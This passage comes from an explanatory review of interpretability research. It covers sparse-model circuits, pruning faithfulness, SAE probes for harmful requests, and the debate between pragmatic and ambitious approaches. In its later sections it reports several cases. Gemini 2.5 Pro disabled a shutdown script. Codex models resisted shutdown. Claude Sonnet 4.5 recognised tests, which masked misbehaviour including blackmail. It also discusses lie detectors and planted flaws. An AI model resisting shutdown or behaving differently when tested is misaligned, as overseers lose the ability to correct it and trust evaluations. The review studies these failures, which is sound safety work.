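where c sets how much each node costs. An on/off switch has no slope for the optimiser to follow, so it uses the slope of a smooth curve as a substitute. The researchers then keep just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They retune the procedure for each model and task, which takes 256 pruning runs.

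The rest of the model contributes less to a circuit's performance here than it did for the IOI circuit. Pruning also removes MLP neurons, and the averages that replace removed activations are computed on ordinary code, so they contain little information about the task.

### Closing a string

A Python string that opens with a single quote has to close with one, and the same goes for double quotes. The model's tokens combine the quote with a bracket, so after `print('hello world` it has to choose `')` over `")`. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

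1. The token embeddings record single and double quotes in separate residual channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote-type classifier, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The head's query is nearly constant, so the last token attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
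4. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

In simplified numbers, the two neurons respond to the example like this:

| Token | `print` | `('` | `hello` | `world` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quote-type classifier | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At "world", the head attends mainly to `('` and copies the −1, so the model closes the string with a single quote.

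Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model closes strings in their task, but their account of what the same parts do in other code is less complete. When they fixed the query at a constant value on ordinary code, the loss rose by 0.000026, about 18% of the increase from setting the query to zero, so the query isn't quite constant. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. Only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning throughout the training data.

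### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. The circuit works out the nesting depth in a crude way:

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head that attends equally to all positions averages the detectors over the text so far. This average represents the depth.
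3. A later head compares the depth with a threshold. It has an attention sink, a fixed quantity that competes with the tokens for attention. Only a large enough depth outweighs the sink, and the head then raises the score of `]]`.

The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among 20 tokens, for an average of 0.1, while a flat list of the same length has one, for an average of 0.05. A threshold of 0.075 would separate them. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average also falls to 0.05, and the circuit should misclassify it as a flat list.

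Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model also makes this mistake, closing long nested lists with a single bracket, and that the errors track the fall in the depth channel's activation. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket earlier in the text would push the average up. When they put one in a code comment, the model closed a flat list with `]]`.

These successful predictions are better evidence than the circuit's ability to do the task on its own, because they are about the full model on inputs not used in the pruning. The prediction about the comment is more convincing than the one about long lists, since any small model might be expected to struggle with long lists. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. They may average brackets too, but they could be making the same mistake through a different mechanism.

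The published circuit also simplifies the model. A head in the next layer does almost the same averaging, so the researchers removed it and strengthened the first head's signal to compensate. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition. In a check on ordinary code, replacing the second head's signal with a linear function of the first head's signal raised the loss by 0.0007, while removing it altogether raised the loss by 0.004.

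### How much of each circuit is separate

The researchers only partly interpreted a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the name `current` to the position of the value, and a later head finds that name and copies the value there. An induction head depends on much the same two steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a researcher-day to interpret. The team hopes researchers will eventually be able to find circuits by following edges, without choosing a task first. This search should be easier when a circuit's parts have few connections to the rest of the model.

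| Circuit | Edges connecting its parts to the rest of the model | Could researchers find it without data from the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 41 | Probably |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the simplified account | Probably not |

### Smaller circuits at a high price

The researchers measured the benefit of sparsity by pruning a sparse and a dense model that predict ordinary code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

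Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and improves prediction. More training data also improves prediction but generally makes the circuits larger.

Another measure of interpretability gave a different result from circuit size. A node is easier to explain if it matters only whether it is on or off, so Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to two values and measured how well the circuit still worked. By this measure, models of a given size generally did better when more of their weights were nonzero, although the results were noisy.

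Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. This is partly because their nonzero weights are scattered, while chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. Training also computes updates for all the weights that are currently zero. Gao and colleagues expect better software to make sparse models more efficient, but think they can never be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable.

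In a forum post about *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao says the method is unlikely ever to be used to train frontier models directly. The main aim is a fully interpreted model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. Training one would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an equally capable dense model, if that ratio held at the larger scale. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, since the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

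### Bridges to a dense model

Since dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. A bridge is similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that its dictionary entries are channels of a working model.

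Training adds three penalties to the sparse model's usual loss. The first is for errors in translating between the dense and sparse models, in either direction. For the second, the researchers run the dense model up to one of the bridges, finish in the sparse model, and penalise any difference from the dense model's normal prediction. The third does the same, but starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP layers, and each could come from either model, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible mixtures. Training uses only those that switch models once.

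The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the string-closing task, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from "double" to "single" and used a bridge to translate the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In the other task, the model has to write a colon after `while True` but start a new line after `return True`. A similar change made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

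These tests show that some changes carry over, but they don't show that the two models compute their answers in the same way. The researchers chose the channels by hand, and they might have found a direction for quote type just by comparing the dense model's activations on the two kinds of string. Sparse and dense models do tend to predict the same tokens poorly, which is some indirect evidence that they are similar. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points.

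For frontier models, the researchers suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples involving deception or refusals. That would save computation, but it would bring back the usual drawback of studying one behaviour at a time.

### Circuits that the full model does not use

In 2026, a participant in Anthropic's fellows programme repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one for matching a pronoun to a name and for a simplified indirect object identification (IOI) task. Only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits for telling questions from statements. The circuits looked interpretable, but further tests suggested that they can misrepresent what the model does.

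One test of pruning used a nonsensical task, in which the correct word after an opening such as "when Leo ran home," was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A language model would not have learned this rule in training, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

Pruning can produce a behaviour like this by removing only one of two parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one node adds 2 to the score of "when" after a female name and another subtracts 2. In the full model, the name then has no net effect on the score, but in a circuit that contains only the first node, it raises the score by 2. When an optimiser can choose among thousands of nodes, there are many ways for this to happen.

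Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. In a circuit for the pronoun task, one attention head attended equally to every token, but in the full model it attends to the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes carried information only from names, but it left out the step that locates the name in the full model.

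The simplified IOI task tested how well circuits generalise. Given "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should predict "him", referring to Leo. The pruning data always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name or use a shortcut and choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right 89% of the time on such pairs and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, as they would be if they used the shortcut.

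Unlike the original, the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Its author now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. The author also says the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and reveal little about whether sparse training is promising.

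Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires a circuit to keep working when researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on training data, not only its average. Activations that an explanation treats as equivalent must also be interchangeable. The researchers argued that fixing nodes at their averages is still unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. The nonsense task weakens this argument because the pruning algorithm searches for unusual combinations of activations that help, even though most may be harmful.

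This criticism applies more to the 16-fold difference in circuit size than to the string and bracket circuits. The size difference depends on the pruning algorithm alone, whereas the researchers checked the individual circuits by hand and, for brackets, correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. They used the same algorithm to prune the dense models, so its flaws could have affected the results for either kind of model.

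The replication's author proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up whatever is left, so a few weak nodes can have a large effect. A partial remedy is to fix the divisors used in normalisation at their values in the full model. When the author did this, circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

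A commenter suggested removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, rather than all of them, so that a circuit could not depend on one convenient combination of deletions. This is close to the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues used in their proofs. The commenter would require the same harmful subset for a whole batch of inputs, because an adversary choosing a new subset for each input might exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

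### What single weights do across all text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when a single weight matters across text like the model's training data, without pruning or hand-picked tasks. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to another language model, which proposed up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the positions where the weight matters.

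To score a function, the researchers let the weight work only where the function is true and calculate

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L) / (L_0 − L).

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_0 is the loss with the weight removed, and L_f is the loss when the weight is used only where the function is true. If the three losses are 2.34000, 2.34040 and 2.34004, recovery is 0.9, so the function accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. The researchers repeat the calculation using the weight only where the function is false, and this second recovery should be close to zero. A weight counts as interpretable if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the function is true at no more than half of all positions. For instance, one weight in OpenAI's model has almost no effect except at the words "import" and "from".

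The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strict test uses ten more samples of text and requires a weight's average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
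| Pythia, 70 million parameters, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), the version of this work presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports ranges of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These ranges match the results on new text before the strict test.

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they have the same architecture and training data. In these models, sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

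Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that weights set to zero are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because those weights do nothing. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of these may still have a simple role that the test missed, because the functions usually test a single token, rarely cover more than two or three adjacent ones, and cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person".

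The functions also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They can still add detail to a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as challenging to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Several groups have tried other ways to get some of the benefit.

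*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but lets only eight be active at a time. The researchers looked for circuits behind 15 single predictions, and 14 of these needed no more than 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Because the model's real units are known, they could also use it to test other methods. The directions a transcoder found had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder.

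Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. They added a switch to each connection between two tokens in an attention head, then fine-tuned the already trained model to turn off as many switches as possible while keeping its loss close to the original. This left 0.44% of the connections on and raised the loss from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits in models fine-tuned this way needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The weights, including those in the MLPs, remain dense, so the method simplifies how information moves between tokens more than what the model does with it at each position.

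*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained model's weights and approximates a matrix W as the product AB of two sparse matrices. Each unit between A and B then connects a few inputs to a few outputs. In a test on one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model, circuits needed fewer edges with this method than with an equally accurate transcoder.

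They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. After fine-tuning, the model's loss was 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch on more than 100 times as much text. The circuits they found in the model trained from scratch failed the test of necessity on two of four tasks, including IOI. This is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' method, because only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, compared with about 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. The fine-tuned model's circuits may differ from the ones GPT-2 uses, because its fine-tuning rewarded good predictions of text, not agreement with the original model.

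## Google DeepMind's turn to partial understanding

Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI still hope to explain everything in a model as capable as GPT-3. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up that kind of ambition in 2025. Neel Nanda, who earlier reverse engineered the network that adds modulo 113, leads the team. In March it cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in December it urged more researchers to accept a partial understanding of a model if that is enough to solve a practical problem. The March decision was much narrower than the December recommendation, and narrower than one prominent critique reported.

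### The decision of March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) announced in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that their team would give lower priority to "fundamental SAE research for the moment" but keep using SAEs as a tool. The team planned to do other interpretability research instead, comparing different versions of a model and studying both models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before they answer. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

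Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) opened *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* by claiming that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Later in the essay, they correctly identified SAEs as the area the team had cut back. The opening claim would have been closer to the truth in December, although even then the team continued to study the insides of models. That month it released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public collection of SAEs.

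### Detecting harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. Smith and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs help with a practical task that has known answers. The task was to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. A harmful request still counted as harmful if the user added a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model comply. Asking how many words a harmful text contains counted as harmless.

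The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which turns the model's activations h into a score:

score = w · h + b.

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The alternative was a sparse probe, which uses the strengths f of only k features from an SAE's dictionary:

score = v₁f₁ + … + vₖfₖ + c.

The researchers expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every activation, so it might rely on patterns that separate harmful from harmless prompts only in the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

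The training set had 4,046 prompts, and a further 1,014 came from the same sources. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and included jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that the probes had not been trained on. For example, the training prompts included requests to count the words in a text, while those from the different datasets included requests to repeat a text in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and on new prompts from the same sources, and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Five or more features closed most of the gap. Probes with about 20 did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but noticeably worse than the linear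 probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

SAEs also lose information that a probe could use. The researchers trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, and these scored lower than probes on the original activations. The table shows the differences.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts, same sources | Unfamiliar prompts |
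|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A reconstruction uses all the active features, so this difference can't be due to the probe using too few of them. The reconstruction apparently leaves out something that matters little on familiar prompts but helps a probe generalise.

Smith and colleagues could not determine how much of the failure was fundamental. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. The dictionary might instead lack the right concepts or represent them badly, which better training could fix. It might also represent misleading patterns as cleanly as useful ones, so that making a probe sparse would not steer it toward the useful ones.

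### How much the probe comparison shows

The linear probe was nearly perfect, so the experiment could show that SAEs were worse for this task, but not that they were noticeably better. It also tested only one concept.

SAEs had also helped the linear probe. While inspecting SAE features, the researchers noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on punctuation and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

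Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on many more datasets. Sparse probes rarely won, and mainly when many labels were wrong or training data was scarce. The team could also find misleading patterns in a dataset without an SAE, by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a better simple method. The study supports the Google DeepMind result but isn't fully independent of it, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

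Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse related to biology. They took each feature's highest value in the prompt, which helps when the relevant information is spread over many tokens. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from taking the highest value in their task, perhaps because Gemma gathers information about harmful content at the end of the user's message.

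Smith and colleagues call their probe results disheartening but not enough on their own to change the team's priorities. Other groups had also reported poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or to steer them, and clear successes were rare. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find important tasks where they beat simpler methods.

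### Choosing a problem before a method

The Google DeepMind team generalised this reasoning in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team recommends that researchers first choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. Researchers then need a proxy task that they can check on current models and that tracks progress towards the goal. They should, the team says, try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop complicated methods only if these fail.

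The team made the proposal partly because it regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between an SAE's accuracy and its sparsity, without knowing what a given improvement would let anyone do. It now thinks it learned far more from practical tasks. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to study would do better to build a dataset.

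The team does not consider toy models or very small language models such as GPT-2 small reliably useful to study. These models differ so much from the most advanced ones that a finding may be a quirk of the small model. The team would support such projects only with an unusually convincing argument for how they will help.

Its main example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in activation space associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

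This is good evidence that a score of 0% did not show the model to be safe, but weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%, because the subtracted direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, and removing those could itself cause some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind mentions this possibility but doubts that it happened here. It also reports that several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours being tested. The result therefore depends on which direction researchers choose, and choosing correctly would require knowing more about what each one represents.

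The work behind this example also only partly followed the Google DeepMind team's advice. Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if the model believed it was in real use, and explored until they found something, rather than starting with a proxy task. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges this and allows for exploratory projects, but recommends limiting them, ideally to two weeks, and then running a test that does not depend on interpretability concepts. It thinks Lindsey's team can relax these rules because they have unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

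In a second case, the researchers worked without access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a setting where it could disable a script that would shut it down, and it sometimes did so. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

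Changing the prompt showed that unclear priorities were necessary for the behaviour in this setting, a useful result that would have taken much longer to reach by tracing a circuit. But it doesn't establish that confusion was the only cause, and the explanation may not apply to other models. The research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.

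### What a partial explanation can miss

A proxy task can mislead researchers who optimise for it too hard. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly tells itself to lie. It would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but fail on a model that deceives people without admitting it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different concern, that the projects with the best scores will survive whether or not anyone understands the model better. Interpretability methods take extra work, and pragmatic researchers compare them with methods that skip it. The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can predict how a small change to a prompt will affect a model, or try to discover a goal that someone else has secretly trained into it. This answers the concern when researchers choose such tasks, but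 not when their only aim is a higher score.

It is also hard to know how much of a model a partial explanation has to cover. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from around the end of 2023, one participant argued that even 90% could be far too little. If a crude baseline has a loss of 5 and the full model has a loss of 2, an explanation that accounts for 98% of the improvement would have a loss of 2.06. If an older and weaker model also has a loss of 2.06, the explanation might cover only what the older model could already do. The participant estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform only at about the level of GPT-3.5, and suggested 99% as a standard. One of the best explanations at the time covered 77% of what a single attention head in GPT-2 small does, or 30% to 40% by a stricter test.

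The other participant replied that GPT-4 is much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places, rather than slightly better everywhere. An explanation could cover those places and leave out much else. This is plausible, but we can't tell from an overall percentage whether an explanation covers the crucial places. The same participant accepted that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would require about 99.9%.

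Nanda discussed a more modest goal with Rob Wiblin in an *80,000 Hours Podcast* interview recorded in July 2025. The episode's summary describes it as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, which should help people "muddle through" if they combine it with other methods. Taken literally, this would catch a given concept about 81% of the time if the misses were random. Several separate safeguards of that quality could work well together, but they would be much less effective if their misses were concentrated on the same unusual inputs or if a model had learned to avoid detection.

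### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind published its proposal, Leo Gao defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, where each test gives a little information and the overall picture may be wrong. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which lets a programmer see many mistaken assumptions at once. This would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be pretending to cooperate.

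Gao also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working in future models. Someone who only knows that subtracting a direction changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour has little reason to expect the same result in a model with a different design.

Gao also disagrees that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from a written explanation and see whether the model gets worse. They can also test circuits by causal scrubbing, the strict test that OpenAI's sparse circuits did not pass. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strongest measures available, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. However, those measures can't guide researchers until some method scores above zero, so for now they have to rely on weaker ones.

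As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small with later circuits in sparse models, which need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours he considers similarly complex. He concedes the comparison is awkward because OpenAI trained new models instead of explaining an existing one. He hopes researchers would learn from a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

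One reader replied that a large model contains too much detail for any human to understand fully. Looking up only the relevant details would not be enough, because hidden structure elsewhere could still change the answer. Gross and colleagues met this problem in their proofs. The reader asked why the approach should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao would accept a good but unproven argument instead. The reader still wanted such research to continue, because it seems more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different AI systems.

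Another reader supported Gao, arguing that there is a limit to what pragmatic methods can achieve. If developers use a probe to decide which models to keep, they may select models whose bad behaviour the probe can't detect. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of the behaviour instead. This seems a good reason to want full understanding, but it doesn't make full understanding more achievable.

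The Alignment Research Center (ARC) belongs to the ambitious side but criticises it for neglecting slightly complex networks. ARC's failure to explain a network with 432 parameters could equally persuade someone to join the pragmatists, and ARC accepts that its networks may mainly help the field "reckon with the magnitude of the challenge". By January 2026 it was also focusing less on full understanding than on estimates that match random sampling, which it generally considers easier. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because people need not understand the result.

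### Whether complex systems can be compressed

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that large models have the kind of explanation ambitious researchers want. In some systems, a huge number of weak interactions produce patterns that are easier to study at a higher level. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule to predict the weather, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they add, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

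They also argue that any large compression has to leave out unusual cases. A model needs much of its complexity for inputs where no simple rule gives the right answer, and failures on these inputs are often dangerous. They prefer representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns.

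The argument is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but a long explanation could work if the network's parts were separate enough. Programmers maintain software with millions of lines of code, more than any of them could hold in memory, by reading the parts they need. A single behaviour may also have a short explanation even when the whole model does not, as the circuit for closing strings suggests. Erdil's size estimates for GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o differ by a factor of nine, so models can shrink a good deal, but going from a terabyte to a kilobyte would require a factor of a billion.

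The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, and it applies to representation engineering too. A direction for honesty summarises a very large number of computations and is not guaranteed to remain accurate on strange inputs. Higher-level explanations are shorter, but they still leave out details.

Hendrycks and Hiscott list disappointing results to support their argument. In work from 2020, for example, saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of a network with random values, so the maps could not have reflected much of what the network had learned. They conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post hosted by Stanford University, gives counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier, and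 the discovery of induction heads later led to improvements in another type of language model. These examples contradict Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion, but they do not support the case for full understanding, because partial understanding was enough in each.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the complexity of neural networks. They argue that simple regularities lie beneath the complicated details, and that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network. For example, researchers can already choose a good learning rate (the size of each training step) on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one, provided they scale the settings correctly. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a theory that would mostly predict overall quantities, much as physicists describe a gas without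 following each molecule.

This answers the claim that complex systems can't be explained, but it doesn't show that researchers can trace each decision through a model. Simon and colleagues say their theory would be too low-level to explain what a network's representations mean. They expect interpretability researchers to study meaning, and hope to make that work more rigorous by testing common assumptions, such as that features are directions.

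### Amodei's forecast

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way, like an MRI scan, to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He based his optimism on the features and circuits Anthropic had found in its Claude models, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

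Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so the comparison suits their approach better. They have a point, since finding most problems with a scan doesn't require a complete explanation. Amodei writes of fully revealing a model's inner workings, but his position here is closer to the pragmatists' than that suggests. However, he also hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically, which would require knowing about inputs that nobody has tried.

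Amodei's forecast is for between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to judge. He worried that it might come true too late, because he thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

The 2027 goal will be difficult to assess because nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model. Researchers can get around this by planting a problem. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team trained a flaw into a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Google DeepMind praises what appears to be the same exercise but points out that the investigators had access to data that included some of the obviously suspicious training documents. Some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a flaw that nobody had planted.
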